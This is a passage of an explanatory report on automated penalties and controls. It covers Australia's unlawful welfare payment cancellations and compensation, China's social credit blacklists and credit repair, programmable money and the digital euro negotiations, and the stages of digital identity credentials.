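The 2022 Act also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in employment services, but it set no deadline. DEWR drafted the framework during 2022 and 2023, then put it aside after the royal commission on Robodebt so that it would match government-wide rules on automated decisions.

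The ombudsman thought the delay unreasonable, despite understanding the wish for consistency, because DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR replied that many of the protections already existed in practice. This reply is weak because the draft would have required quality checks on the design of automated processes, and DEWR's existing checks had missed the error. The department consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026. By late October, four and a half years after the Act, it was still considering the responses, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

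### Compensation for the 964

For each of the 985 cancellations, DEWR asked whether an official who had used the discretion properly would have cancelled the payment anyway. If so, it recommended no compensation unless the person supplied new information that changed the result. By December 2025 it had recommended payments to about two-thirds of the 964, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80. The average was A$1,445, or roughly four weeks' benefit, which suggests that most people got back the payments they had missed and little else.

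The department said each case needed individual attention because the government's scheme for defective administration compensates actual loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman said this approach was neither fair nor reasonable. People had to find evidence of their circumstances from up to three years earlier to correct the agencies' mistake, and anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. In his first report, the ombudsman had suggested planning to correct cases in bulk as well as individually.

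DEWR's test also depended on records that were often poor. The ombudsman watched Services Australia's interviews and found that the providers' notes on people's histories were minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of the agency's findings that someone was not capable of their tasks were based on information the person had only just disclosed. A file that seemed to justify a cancellation may therefore have been missing the facts that would have counted against it.

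Providers are supposed to help job seekers, but they also record the demerits that move people towards the penalty zone. The ombudsman found that reviewers overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions, and that action against providers by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) did not seem to reflect this. DEWR had also rated some providers "moderate" on measures for which it had too little data. Once a person is in the penalty zone, the system automatically suspends their payment if they fail to meet a requirement. The ombudsman recommended giving people five days to explain first.

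The pause did not apply to every part of the system. DEWR told the ombudsman that it was holding back the cancellations manually. In February 2025, seven months after the cancellations had stopped, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could end their payments.

### Cancellations resume

In December 2025 the government set aside money for human decision-makers and for wider compensation. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that, under the new process, a person's circumstances would be considered before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for missed obligations. Shepparton News reported in June 2026 that DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, had told a Senate committee that the repair work was more complex and would take longer than planned.

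On 19 October 2026 DEWR announced that two powers would return a week later: cancellation for failing to reconnect within four weeks, a period the software had miscounted, and suspension for refusing suitable work. Cancellations of the kind that affected the 964 remain paused, and DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027.

DEWR argues that it can resume the penalties because it has fixed the specific fault. The system now uses the correct dates, and the notices explain what a person must do, by when, and how to request a review. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan made the restart conditional on testing and argued that DEWR has a duty to run its systems within the law parliament enacted. This case has some force, because software can count days reliably once someone has specified the task correctly, and officials have no authority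 to abolish a penalty by leaving it switched off.

The five advocacy bodies, all members of a group that DEWR consults on the framework, objected that DEWR had not shown that its process was lawful. They pointed out that the Digital Protections Framework was still missing and that people often waited more than three hours on the phone line for help with unfair penalties. Before the pause, these rules had led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year. The department replied that IT changes and better guidance and training were under way (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*).

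The sharpest dispute is over who decides to cancel a payment. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) warns that payments can again end without human oversight. Duggan's statement mentions improved guidance for decision-makers in the resumed cancellations, but lists human involvement among the safeguards for the powers still paused. That is narrower than the December 2025 promise, which covered any decision to cancel. The centre adds that when the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, was asked about the framework, she called its legality "a matter for the secretary".

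Suspensions for other missed tasks had never stopped. The Antipoverty Centre cites DEWR data showing that providers issued 618,000 suspension notices between July and September 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter. The advocates oppose compulsory tasks altogether and want the government to abolish the whole framework, including these suspensions, so correcting the software would not satisfy them. Their narrower demand, that the legal safeguards come before the penalties, is harder for DEWR to dismiss because parliament required the safeguards in the same Act that created the discretion.

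DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, starting with the people its records suggest are most likely to qualify. The invitations cover reconnection cancellations between December 2020 and December 2025 and do not guarantee payment. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) confirmed that the penalties had restarted, but no figures on their results had appeared by early December. Anyone who received a reconnection notice on the first day had until 23 November to respond, and DEWR publishes its compliance data only quarterly.

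## How China's blacklists spread one penalty across many services

The Australian framework can stop only the benefit that a job seeker's tasks are attached to, while under China's blacklists, one court or agency records a breach and other bodies then refuse unrelated services. Someone who ignores a court judgment, for example, may be unable to buy a plane ticket. The lists are part of the social credit system, a loose collection of programmes for recording whether people, companies and public bodies obey the law and keep their agreements.

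### Scores, blacklists and company ratings

China's government does not give every citizen a score that rises and falls with behaviour and determines what that person may do, although many people outside China imagine that it does. Such a score was not part of the original plan either, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

Chinese media have added to the confusion. Beijing Review's *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement* confirms to curious Americans that China assigns a "social credit score", but mostly describes records of legal compliance. It also covers Sesame Credit, a private score from 350 to 950 calculated by an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba. Customers with a high score can avoid paying a hotel deposit.

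Some cities did score their residents. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave each adult 1,000 points, then added points for good deeds such as volunteering and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. MERICS found that pilots of this kind had ended or become voluntary by 2022. The central government had banned punishments for low scores, so participants could lose only minor rewards. Few people joined. About 5 per cent of residents had activated an account in Xiamen, 1.5 per cent in Wuhu and 15 per cent in Hangzhou, and fewer used one regularly. Officials in Weihai, the larger city that administers Rongcheng, left jaywalking and parking fines out of their score, and a plan in Suzhou to penalise video gamers was never carried out.

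Company ratings are more widespread, because businesses are the system's main target. Tax offices, customs and environmental regulators each grade companies by their own methods, and a good grade can mean fewer inspections. Ratings for the same conduct can also differ from place to place.

A person or company is either on a blacklist or not, and most of the serious penalties follow from being on one. MERICS counted just over 700,000 people and companies on the blacklists of 28 model cities, or 0.5 per cent of their population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the entries were for people who had not paid what a court had ordered.

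### One debt on the court's list

China's Supreme People's Court opened its public list of judgment defaulters in 2013. Suppose a court orders a builder to pay a former worker 60,000 yuan (about US$8,500) in unpaid wages. He misses the deadline, and the worker asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court warns the builder that it may add him to the list, and searches for his bank accounts and property.

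Under the Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules, a court can list a debtor only if it finds that he can pay but refuses, or that he has done something such as hiding his assets. Poverty alone is not a ground for listing. The court's president signs the decision, which takes effect at once. A judge therefore considers the case before software enforces the result in many places, whereas in the welfare systems software often acted before any official had considered the case.

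The court publishes the builder's name and part of his identity number, and shares his record with other bodies. By 2019 the Supreme People's Court had agreed with 60 government entities to punish defaulters jointly, according to China Services Info's *courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, has issued a memorandum on sharing records of cheating in government procurement, for example. The finance ministry puts its list on a national platform and keeps it up to date, and the other signatories retrieve the names from there. The memorandum has 29 signatories, including the aviation authority, the national railway company and the All-China Women's Federation.

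When the builder tries to book a flight or a seat on one of the fastest trains, the ticketing system recognises his identity number and refuses the sale, though he can still take slower trains. He also can't join the civil service, bid for government contracts or run a state-owned company. These penalties appear in the *National Basic List of Punishments for Untrustworthiness*, published by the NDRC and the People's Bank of China (2025), the country's central bank. Under the same list, banks decide for themselves whether to lend more strictly, so one bank might refuse him a loan and another might not.

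The surest way for him to get off the list is to pay, and the court should then delete his entry within three working days. If he thinks the listing was wrong, he can ask the court to correct it, and the court has 15 days to decide. He can then appeal to the next higher court, which has another 15 days, but the penalties continue during the appeal.

A builder with no money is in a harder position, because he can remain banned from flights and fast trains even after the court removes him from the list. The court should remove him if it has suspended enforcement for lack of assets and at least two further searches have found nothing. But the travel ban also rests on a separate order restricting his spending, which a court can impose on any debtor who misses the deadline. That order normally lasts until he pays, offers security or the creditor agrees to lift it. China has no nationwide personal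 bankruptcy law that could write off the debt, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), which passes most national laws, did not include one in its legislative plan for the year.

A determined debtor can also get around the checks. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a man surnamed Gu who bought flights and fast-train tickets despite the ban and took 25 trips abroad. The court had frozen his bank account, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his payment app and made more than 100 transfers. A court eventually convicted him of refusing to comply with a judgment.

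### How many people are on it

The *Financial Times* reported in late 2023 that the court list had reached a record 8.54 million people, about 0.6 per cent of the population. The Supreme People's Court then announced the first fall in a decade. The figures that CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, took from the court's annual report are for new entries, although China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) presents the fall as one in the number of people on the list. Courts added nearly 2.46 million entries in 2024, 23.4 per cent fewer than the year before, which implies about 3.2 million in 2023.

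The decline slowed in 2025, when courts added 2.34 million entries, about 5 per cent fewer than in 2024. They removed 2.67 million that year, according to Xi Danni's *Supreme People's Court keeps up high pressure on dishonest conduct* (2026). On these figures, the list shrank by about 330,000 entries. The number of people listed may have fallen by a different amount, because one debtor can be listed more than once.

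Cao quotes a court official who calls the fall in listings a "positive signal" that enforcement is working. The court also says pressure from the list has made 18.85 million debtors pay since it began, but that count includes any who would have paid anyway. The court says it wants "honest but unfortunate" debtors to return to the market, so judges may be choosing to list fewer people. Xi Danni reports that the number of enforcement cases has remained high. If as many creditors still need a court's help, better behaviour by debtors can explain only part of the fall.

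### The case for joint punishment

The government's slogan is that someone who breaks trust in one place should face restrictions everywhere. In a 2018 notice, the NDRC and the central bank attributed the slogan to Xi Jinping, China's leader, and argued that dishonesty was still common in some regions and industries because the consequences were too light. According to MERICS, a company that sold unsafe food or ran a scam could once move elsewhere and start again because only one regulator had punished it.

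People who gain from enforcement are often poor themselves. In 2025 courts recovered about 45.9 billion yuan in cases over matters such as unpaid wages and child support. The flight ban may do more to get the worker in the example paid than another search of the builder's bank accounts. Gong Jiong, an economist quoted by Beijing Review, says reliable records also help honest small businesses borrow.

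Beijing Review also claims that the travel restrictions don't affect defaulters' basic living needs. That is mostly true of flights and expensive hotels, although a salesman who can't travel quickly may find it harder to earn what he owes. It is less true of the system as a whole, because the NDRC and central bank's catalogue of credit records includes about 40 blacklists, among them lists for social assistance, public rental housing and health insurance.

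Officials have also used the lists for purposes that have little to do with debt. This gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose is called function creep. MERICS reports that some schools refused places to the children of defaulters, and that authorities in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Penalties can also be disproportionate. A debt of about 600 yuan put one person on the same list as companies that had defaulted on billions.

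### What researchers disagree about

Researchers broadly agree that the system is fragmented. *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, traces this to rivalry between ministries and tension between Beijing and local governments. MERICS found that only 10 to 25 per cent of records for various industry blacklists reached the central databases, and that even the best-organised databases fell short of 90 per cent. Officials did much of the work by filling in spreadsheets. These findings are several years old, and data sharing may have improved since.

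It is less clear whether fragmentation protects people. A penalty that never reaches the railway company does no harm there, but corrections can also fail to get through, and people cannot easily check every list that might name them. MERICS cites one foreign company whose serious offence appeared on one official platform but not another, and a survey in which 84 per cent of respondents feared they could be blacklisted without knowing it. Better data sharing would spread both corrections and mistakes faster.

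Chinese experts also disagree about joint punishment. MERICS reports that some legal professionals want it used less against citizens. The economist Dong Ximiao supports it in finance, arguing that it makes the consequences of serious misconduct much more severe. The argument for joint punishment is strongest when the penalty is related to the breach. A man who says he can't afford to pay his worker has a weak claim to first-class travel, but keeping his daughter out of a school punishes her for a debt she doesn't owe.

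### Attempts to limit the penalties

In December 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, responded to complaints of abuse by issuing guidance on penalties for dishonesty. Each blacklist had to have a basis in law or policy, and punishments had to be in proportion to the breach. The guidance also required national catalogues of what agencies could record and how they could punish.

The 2025 edition of the penalty catalogue contains 14 measures of three types. Some take away rights, for example by banning someone from an occupation, from leaving the country or from certain spending. Others withdraw favours, such as subsidies and awards, or bring closer supervision. Banks and other organisations outside government decide on the rest. Public bodies may not take away rights in ways the catalogue doesn't list unless a law or central policy allows it.

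That exception is large because policy documents from the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council count as a sufficient basis, so the leadership can add a penalty without asking the legislature. Provinces and cities can add their own through local regulations. The catalogue has probably stopped some officials from inventing punishments, but it has not reduced the number of permitted ones, since the 2022 edition also had 14 measures of the same three types.

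In March 2025 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council (2025) issued 23 further measures, which describe social credit as a basic institution of the market economy. The measures call for clear rules on listing, appeal and removal, according to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. They also extend blacklisting to property, internet services, recruitment and long-term energy contracts, so the government is applying stricter procedures to more people.

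The financial regulator's new blacklist follows this pattern. The regulator issued the rules in July 2026 and set 1 October as their start date. Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) puts the length of a listing at three years. According to Zhang and Li (2026), in *Financial regulator standardises management of its list of seriously dishonest entities*, there are three grounds for it:

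- a penalty such as the loss of a firm's licence or a lifetime ban from banking
- a severe penalty for one of six kinds of misconduct that seriously disrupts the market
- refusal to obey the regulator despite being able to, once a court has ordered enforcement

Ordinary breaches don't lead to listing. The regulator must notify people before listing them and hear their defence, which is more than the court list offers. Listed people can apply to leave after one year if they meet three conditions. But the effects may outlast the listing. In an interview for *Rules issued for managing the list of seriously dishonest entities* (Ni, 2026), Lou Feipeng, a researcher at a state-owned bank, said approvingly that he expects banks to build the list into their lending decisions and the careers of people in the industry to be constrained for life.

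A national law could settle which penalties are lawful and give people firmer grounds for challenging them. The government had a first draft by December 2020, and the March 2025 measures again promised a law. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, which tracks the bill, still marked it as not enacted in January 2026. The Standing Committee's plan for 2026 does not include the law among the bills for review or those in preparation.

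### What credit repair reverses

Credit repair is the official term for clearing a bad record after the person or company has fixed the problem that caused it. The NDRC's 2023 trial rules made credit repair a right, with exceptions. The rules in force since 1 April 2026 sort records by severity, according to *Corporate Reputation in China* by the law firm CMS.

| Severity | Typical cause | How long the record stays public |
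|---|---|---|
| Serious | Very large fine, lost licence, closure order or entry on a serious blacklist | 1 to 3 years |
| General | Large fine or confiscation of illegal gains | 3 months to 1 year |
| Minor | Warning, small fine or listing for irregular operations | Up to 3 months, or never published |

A company can apply to have its record removed once the minimum period has passed, if it has corrected its conduct and met its obligations. It applies through a national website, Credit China, whose operator must reply within 10 working days, or 20 in a complex case. At the end of the maximum period, the record should disappear without an application. A company that lies in its application gets a new record that stays public for three years. Industry regulators can keep their own standards, and the courts have separate rules for the defaulter list.

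Removing a record does little good if the restriction stays or a copy survives elsewhere. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures for Credit Repair in Market Regulation* (2025) therefore require officials to lift the related restrictions too. Until recently, a Beijing company could clear a penalty from its record while the same breach still appeared in its inspection results. According to CCTV News's *How can companies make up for dishonesty?* (2026), the city now removes both together and automatically clears some records, such as a listing for a late annual report once the company files it. About 285,000 Beijing businesses completed credit repairs in the first half of 2026.

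The People's Bank of China (2025) went further with its separate database of personal borrowing. It decided to hide records of late payments of up to 10,000 yuan each from the years 2020 to 2025 if the borrower had repaid in full by the end of March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply, and the bank could identify those who qualified from the amounts and dates in its database. New Zealand's staff, by contrast, had to read 51,000 files to find the people harmed by the ministry's backlog.

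All this makes individual listings much easier to reverse, but only for people who accept that the listing was right. Repair requires someone to correct their conduct, so a company that did nothing wrong has to challenge the original decision instead. Repair also doesn't compensate anyone for a contract or job lost in the meantime. China Justice Observer's *Rebuild Credit after Discipline?* (2023) notes that repair clears the information about the conduct, not the conduct itself, which is reasonable for someone who did cheat but gives no remedy to someone listed by mistake.

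The repair rules remove names from the lists but do not make the system itself reversible, because the lists, the sharing platform and the principle of joint punishment stay in place. Quick removal may even make it easier for the government to justify new lists. City scoring, which few residents had signed up for, is the main part of social credit that officials have abandoned or made voluntary. However, the 2025 edition of the penalty catalogue is valid for two years, so the government must renew or replace it by March 2027.

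## How digital money can carry conditions on spending

When a Chinese defaulter tries to book a flight, the ticketing system has to compare his identity number with the court's list. Digital money could move that check into the payment, so the airline would not need a copy of the list.

Each unit of programmable money has built-in restrictions on how its holder can spend it, so a unit might pay for bread but not for a plane ticket, or expire after a month. A conditional payment is an ordinary payment that software triggers once agreed conditions hold, such as a refund when a train arrives an hour late. The conditions control only when the money moves, so the passenger can spend the refund on anything.

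Much of the argument concerns central bank digital currency (CBDC), which is digital money issued by a central bank. A retail CBDC is one the public can hold. Banks and private companies can attach conditions to their own digital money too.

### Where the condition sits

| Place | Example | What the shop receives | Who can change the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit of money | Each unit in a food payment works only for food | Restricted money, unless the restriction ends at the till | The issuer of the money |
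| A wrapper around the money | Software locks up ordinary money and releases it only to approved shops | Ordinary money | Whoever controls the wrapper |
| The wallet | An app or card will not pay other shops | Ordinary money | The company or agency that runs the wallet |
| The payment provider's rules | A bank blocks payments to gambling sites | Ordinary money | The bank, or a government that instructs it |

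Only the first row is programmable money in the strict sense, though a shopper whose payment fails may not notice the difference. The last two are already common. For example, American food assistance comes on a card that only authorised shops can accept, but the dollars behind it are ordinary.

The wrapper is a newer design, which Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, set out in a 2023 technical paper on what it calls purpose bound money. The issuer of a voucher locks ordinary digital money inside software that contains the conditions. The recipient can hold the wrapped money, and pass it on if the conditions allow. Once a payment meets the conditions, the software releases the money to the shop, which can spend it without restriction.

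The paper's main argument for this design is that programmable money would split a currency into kinds with different values. A grocer who has to pay rent would not want a dollar that buys only food, and might accept it only at a discount. With a wrapper, all dollars stay interchangeable, and only the voucher is restricted.

### A food voucher, step by step

Suppose a city gives a woman a €50 food voucher of this kind, valid for 30 days at approved shops. She takes €18 of groceries to the till, and the software makes four checks.

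| Check | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Did she approve the payment, for example with a PIN? | Nothing moves. She can try again, but if she has lost her phone, the city has to restore her access. |
| Is the voucher less than 30 days old? | The software refuses the payment and returns the remaining money to the city. |
| Is the shop on the approved list? | The software refuses the payment. She keeps the voucher and can go to another shop. |
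| Does the voucher hold at least €18? | The software refuses the payment, or uses what is left and she pays the difference. |

If all four checks succeed, the grocer receives €18 of ordinary money and €32 stays in the wrapper.

None of these checks covers which items she buys, so she could buy wine. To prevent that, the till would have to send an itemised receipt, and the city could then build up a record of what she eats. She could also escape the condition by returning the groceries for ordinary money, so the designers may want refunds to go back into the wrapper.

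The third check wrongly rejects a purchase if someone has left an approved grocer off the list. She wastes a trip to the shop, but the city can correct the list that afternoon. An expiry error is worse. If her phone breaks on day 28 and she replaces it on day 33, the software has already returned her money without anyone considering her case. The city then has to find the money and issue a new voucher, and she goes without the food in the meantime.

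The designers must also decide what happens when the till cannot reach the list of approved shops. A fail-closed voucher stops working, so an outage leaves the holder unable to buy food. If the voucher is fail-open, the payment goes through, but some money may be spent at shops that aren't on the list. With €50 at stake, the second error seems much smaller.

### Trials in India and China

India has gone furthest in using a CBDC for subsidies. The Reserve Bank of India began its retail trial of the e-rupee in December 2022 and announced in February 2024 that it would add programmability. Under that plan, a government agency could limit a payment to a defined benefit, and a payment's sponsor could set an expiry date or restrict the area where the money could be spent.

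One trial offered loans to tenant farmers. Banks are reluctant to lend to them because they have no title to the land they work. Shaktikanta Das, then the Reserve Bank's governor, said in August 2024 that limiting the loan to seed, fertiliser and similar supplies could reassure a bank enough to lend. The condition might therefore give farmers credit they could not otherwise get. The state of Odisha paid some of the women in its Subhadra cash scheme in e-rupees. In February 2026 the national government began food subsidy trials in Gujarat and Puducherry that give households e-rupees to spend on rations.

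About six million people had signed up for the e-rupee by March 2025, but only about ₹10 billion (US$120 million) was in circulation. Use has also depended on incentives. Daily transactions reached one million in December 2023, when banks paid some staff benefits in e-rupees, and fell to about a tenth of that within six months. These figures measure take-up, not whether the conditions reduced fraud or how often shops wrongly turned people away, which are the results that matter for a subsidy.

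China's digital yuan, the e-CNY, is much larger. By November 2025 people had opened 230 million personal wallets and made payments worth 16.7 trillion yuan since the trials began. An early trial in Shenzhen worked much like the food voucher. In October 2020 the city gave 200 yuan each to 50,000 lottery winners, who had a week to spend it at about 3,400 shops in one district. They spent about 8.8 million of the 10 million yuan, and the city took back the rest.

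The People's Bank of China said in 2021 that it would allow software conditions on the e-CNY as long as they did not impair its use as money. Businesses have used such conditions to protect customers who pay in advance. For example, a tutoring fee can be released lesson by lesson, so that a school that closes cannot keep the whole sum. This is a conditional payment, and the school can spend each instalment freely. Since January 2026, e-CNY balances have earned interest and counted as deposits at the banks that run the wallets, which makes the e-CNY more like an ordinary bank account.

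### How companies freeze stablecoins

A stablecoin is a privately issued digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The two largest, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, already include a way to stop payments. The program that records who owns the coins also holds a list of blocked addresses, which are roughly like account numbers. When someone sends USDC, the program checks both the sender and the recipient against the list. The original USDT program on the Ethereum network checks only the sender, so a frozen address can still receive coins, but its owner can't move them. Tether can also destroy the frozen coins and issue replacements to someone else, such as the victim of a theft.

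The stablecoin issuer Tether had frozen more than US$3 billion by the end of 2025. Much of this was frozen during investigations of fraud and theft, where speed matters because a thief can move coins within minutes. But an issuer can freeze an address before its owner has had any hearing, and the owner then has to persuade the company, which may be in another country, to unfreeze it.

The legal basis for a freeze can also turn out to be wrong. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital coins came from, and Circle promptly froze about US$75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, more than two and a half years after imposing them.

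### What the digital euro texts allow

The European Union plans to pass a law banning programmable money before it has a digital currency. In June 2023 the European Commission proposed a law for a digital euro, which people would hold through banks and other payment providers. The European Central Bank (ECB) can decide to issue it only after the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national governments sit, agree on the law.

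EU governments settled their negotiating position in December 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Single currency Package* (2025) states: "The digital euro shall not be programmable money." It defines programmable money as units with an "intrinsic logic that limits each unit's full fungibility". Fungibility means that any unit can replace any other. The preamble gives as examples money that buys only certain goods and money that expires after a set time.

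The same article allows conditional payments, provided the payer and payee have agreed the conditions. The ECB may write standards for them and add a function that reserves funds for a later payment. The Council's examples include standing orders and machines that buy electricity when it is cheap. The payment provider holds these conditions, so if it breaks down and the ECB lets its customers move to another provider, they keep their digital euros but have to set up their conditional payments again.

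Parliament confirmed its own position on 9 July 2026. It rejected objections from two right-wing groups, according to *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (Bonini, 2026). The underlying committee report (European Parliament, 2026) also uses the term "conditional payments" for what others call programmable payments. *Europe's digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (Freshfields, 2026), a law firm's comparison of the two positions, does not list programmability among the open disputes. The main disputes are over which businesses must accept the digital euro, who sets the limit on each person's holdings, what fees shops pay, and the details of privacy.

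Both positions are meant to keep the ECB from knowing who is paying. The Council wants a settlement system in which central banks cannot link a payment to an identifiable person. Parliament would bar the ECB from any access to people's identification data, according to the European Parliament's *Establishment of the digital euro* (2026). Payment providers would still know their customers, as banks do now.

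The Council's draft does include one automatic check on people. Providers would have to compare their customers with the EU's financial sanctions lists at least once a day, and would stop checking those lists at every payment. The draft makes this change because, when banks check each payment, the large majority of those they flag involve nobody under sanctions. An instant payment leaves no time to find that out, so the bank rejects any payment it flags. A daily check gives the provider time to look into a match before the customer tries to pay.

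Sanctions imposed by other countries became a sticking point in the final negotiations over the digital euro. The Council's draft lets providers comply with sanctions other than the EU's own, so a bank with American business might refuse to serve a judge of the International Criminal Court who is under US sanctions. A negotiating session of more than 14 hours ended without agreement at 4.30 on the morning of 19 November, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026), which relays a report by the Italian news agency ANSA. The negotiators had not settled whether people under such sanctions should have access to digital euro payments, or how to divide the costs between banks and shops.

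The talks were still open on 3 December, when Zazoom's *Euro digitale a rischio flop* (2026) described them as focused on costs and limits. Piero Cipollone of the ECB's executive board had urged lawmakers to finish by the end of the year, as EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) reports. The ECB is preparing a trial for the second half of 2027, in which the users will be its own staff and those of 19 national central banks. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reports that 36 payment providers are taking part. The ECB hopes to be ready to issue the currency in 2029 if the law passes in time.

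### Offline payments

The digital euro would also work without a network, and these offline payments would be much harder to control from a distance. The payer and the payee would hold two devices, such as phones or cards, close together. Tamper-resistant chips in the devices would update both balances, and the payment would be final immediately. The provider would know when a customer loads money onto her device or takes it off, as a bank knows about cash withdrawals, but not what she does with it in between. The Council of the European Union would exempt offline payments from transaction monitoring and from the shared fraud detection system.

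No central computer is involved in an offline payment, so none can stop it. A provider that has frozen someone's account can refuse to load more money onto her device, but she should still be able to spend what she loaded earlier. This protection is incomplete. The chip's makers could program it with an expiry date or a stored list of approved shops, so the legal ban on programmable money matters for offline payments too.

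Privacy of this kind also helps money launderers, which is one reason for limits on how much a device can hold and pay. Under the Council's plan, the Commission could temporarily raise these limits in a disaster or a major cyberattack. Someone who breaks into a chip might spend the same money twice, so Parliament wants the ECB to test for this before the launch. Parliament would protect users from losses caused by outages and technical faults, but only for money held online.

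Parliament's lead negotiator, Fernando Navarrete, originally wanted to launch only the offline version. His draft, described in the European Parliament's *Digital euro*, would have added an online version only if the Commission found no suitable private payment system covering Europe. Neither Parliament nor the Council kept that condition. The Council wants both versions available from the first day, which would provide an online system on which most of the restrictions critics fear could run.

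### Whether a legal ban is enough

If the regulation banned expiring euros, the ECB could not introduce them through its own technical rules, and anyone affected would have a clear ground for going to court. Removing the ban would require the Commission to propose an amendment, and Parliament and a large majority of governments to pass it in public. The digital euro law has taken more than three years. But the EU can act much faster in a crisis, as it did in 2021 when it passed its Covid certificate law in about three months.

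The ban's wording also leaves a gap, because its definition covers units that are not fully interchangeable, and a condition in a wallet or in a provider's rules leaves the units unchanged. The preamble addresses this by adding that conditional payments should not have programmable money as their "object or effect". Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it is not itself binding, so the ban would be stronger if negotiators moved those words into the article. The requirement that both sides agree to a condition also gives little protection to a benefit claimant, who may have no real choice but to accept.

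What an amendment could achieve, and how soon, would depend on what engineers had already built. The online digital euro would have a daily check of customers against a list, a cap on each person's holdings and a way to reserve funds. Blocking a new group of named people would therefore mainly require another list. Stopping people from buying alcohol would take much longer, because shops would have to send details of each purchase and providers would have to write software to read them. The Council also wants the ECB to keep considering new technology for purposes such as privacy and fraud detection. That duty would not override the ban, but upgrades made for those purposes could reduce the work needed to add a restriction later.

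So the ban is useful but not sufficient. It stops officials from acting alone. Not having the software would also slow down a legislature that changed its mind, giving courts and voters time to respond. Neither safeguard protects against a determined government, but ordinary bank accounts don't either. During the 2022 truckers' protests, Canada used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts without court orders. Nearly two years later, a federal court ruled that the government had been wrong to invoke those powers.

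### State control and targeted subsidies

Critics fear that a government could use a CBDC to watch what people buy and cut off those it dislikes. They often cite a 2020 remark by Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. He said central banks would have "absolute control" over the rules for using a CBDC, and the technology to enforce them. A CBDC could also put that control in one place, bypassing commercial banks that might object or delay.

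The ECB replies that the digital euro would never be programmable money, that the bank could not identify users, and that people could still use cash. It also has a practical reason to keep its word, since few people would choose a restricted euro over an unrestricted one. These are good arguments about the digital euro as drafted, but they are weaker about what a future parliament might do, and they do not apply to countries that have no ban on programmable money or no independent courts.

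Supporters of targeted subsidies argue that conditions help public money reach its purpose, and there is some evidence for this. *Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) compared cash, vouchers and food parcels in a randomised trial in northern Ecuador. All three improved diets. Vouchers increased the variety of food the most, while food parcels added the most calories but were the most expensive to deliver. A government that wants people to eat a wider range of food therefore has a reason to prefer vouchers, though cash leaves families free to meet a more urgent need, such as medicine.

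The Ecuador programme ran without a digital currency, and the Singapore design shows that a digital voucher can work without changing the money inside it. The case for subsidies therefore supports conditions on particular payments that a government chooses to make, but gives little support to building conditions into the currency that people earn and save.

### The American position

In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that bars US federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting a retail CBDC unless the law requires it. He cited risks to financial stability, privacy and national sovereignty. A later president could revoke the order, so opponents of a CBDC also want Congress to ban it by law. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would do so.

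That same month Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy coins when they receive a lawful order. So although Americans are protected from a digital dollar issued by the central bank, the private digital dollars that the government favours can still be blocked.

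## How a digital identity becomes a requirement

Welfare offices, railways and payment providers can apply a condition to someone only once they know who she is. A digital identity lets her prove her identity to a computer, and sometimes other facts, such as her age or her right to drive. Governments usually introduce it as a convenience, but it becomes a requirement when the services she depends on stop accepting other proof of identity.

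### The life of a credential

A credential is a digitally signed statement about a person that others can check. Suppose a transport agency issues a driving licence to a woman's phone. The agency uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the text of the licence. A car hire firm uses the matching public key to check whether the agency signed this text and whether anyone has altered it since. The firm needs to contact the agency only to find out whether it has cancelled the licence.

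Different people can lose access at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The issuer establishes who the person is and records her details | People with no birth certificate, or who live far from an enrolment centre |
| Issue | The person receives the credential, and services link it to their own records | People without a suitable phone, or whose name has two spellings in two databases |
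| Presentation | The person shows the credential | People who have lost their phone, or are too ill to reach the counter |
| Checking | The service tests whether the credential is genuine and belongs to her | Manual workers with worn fingerprints, or everyone when the network fails |
| Revocation | The issuer makes the credential invalid | People wrongly recorded as dead, or whom a new rule disqualifies |

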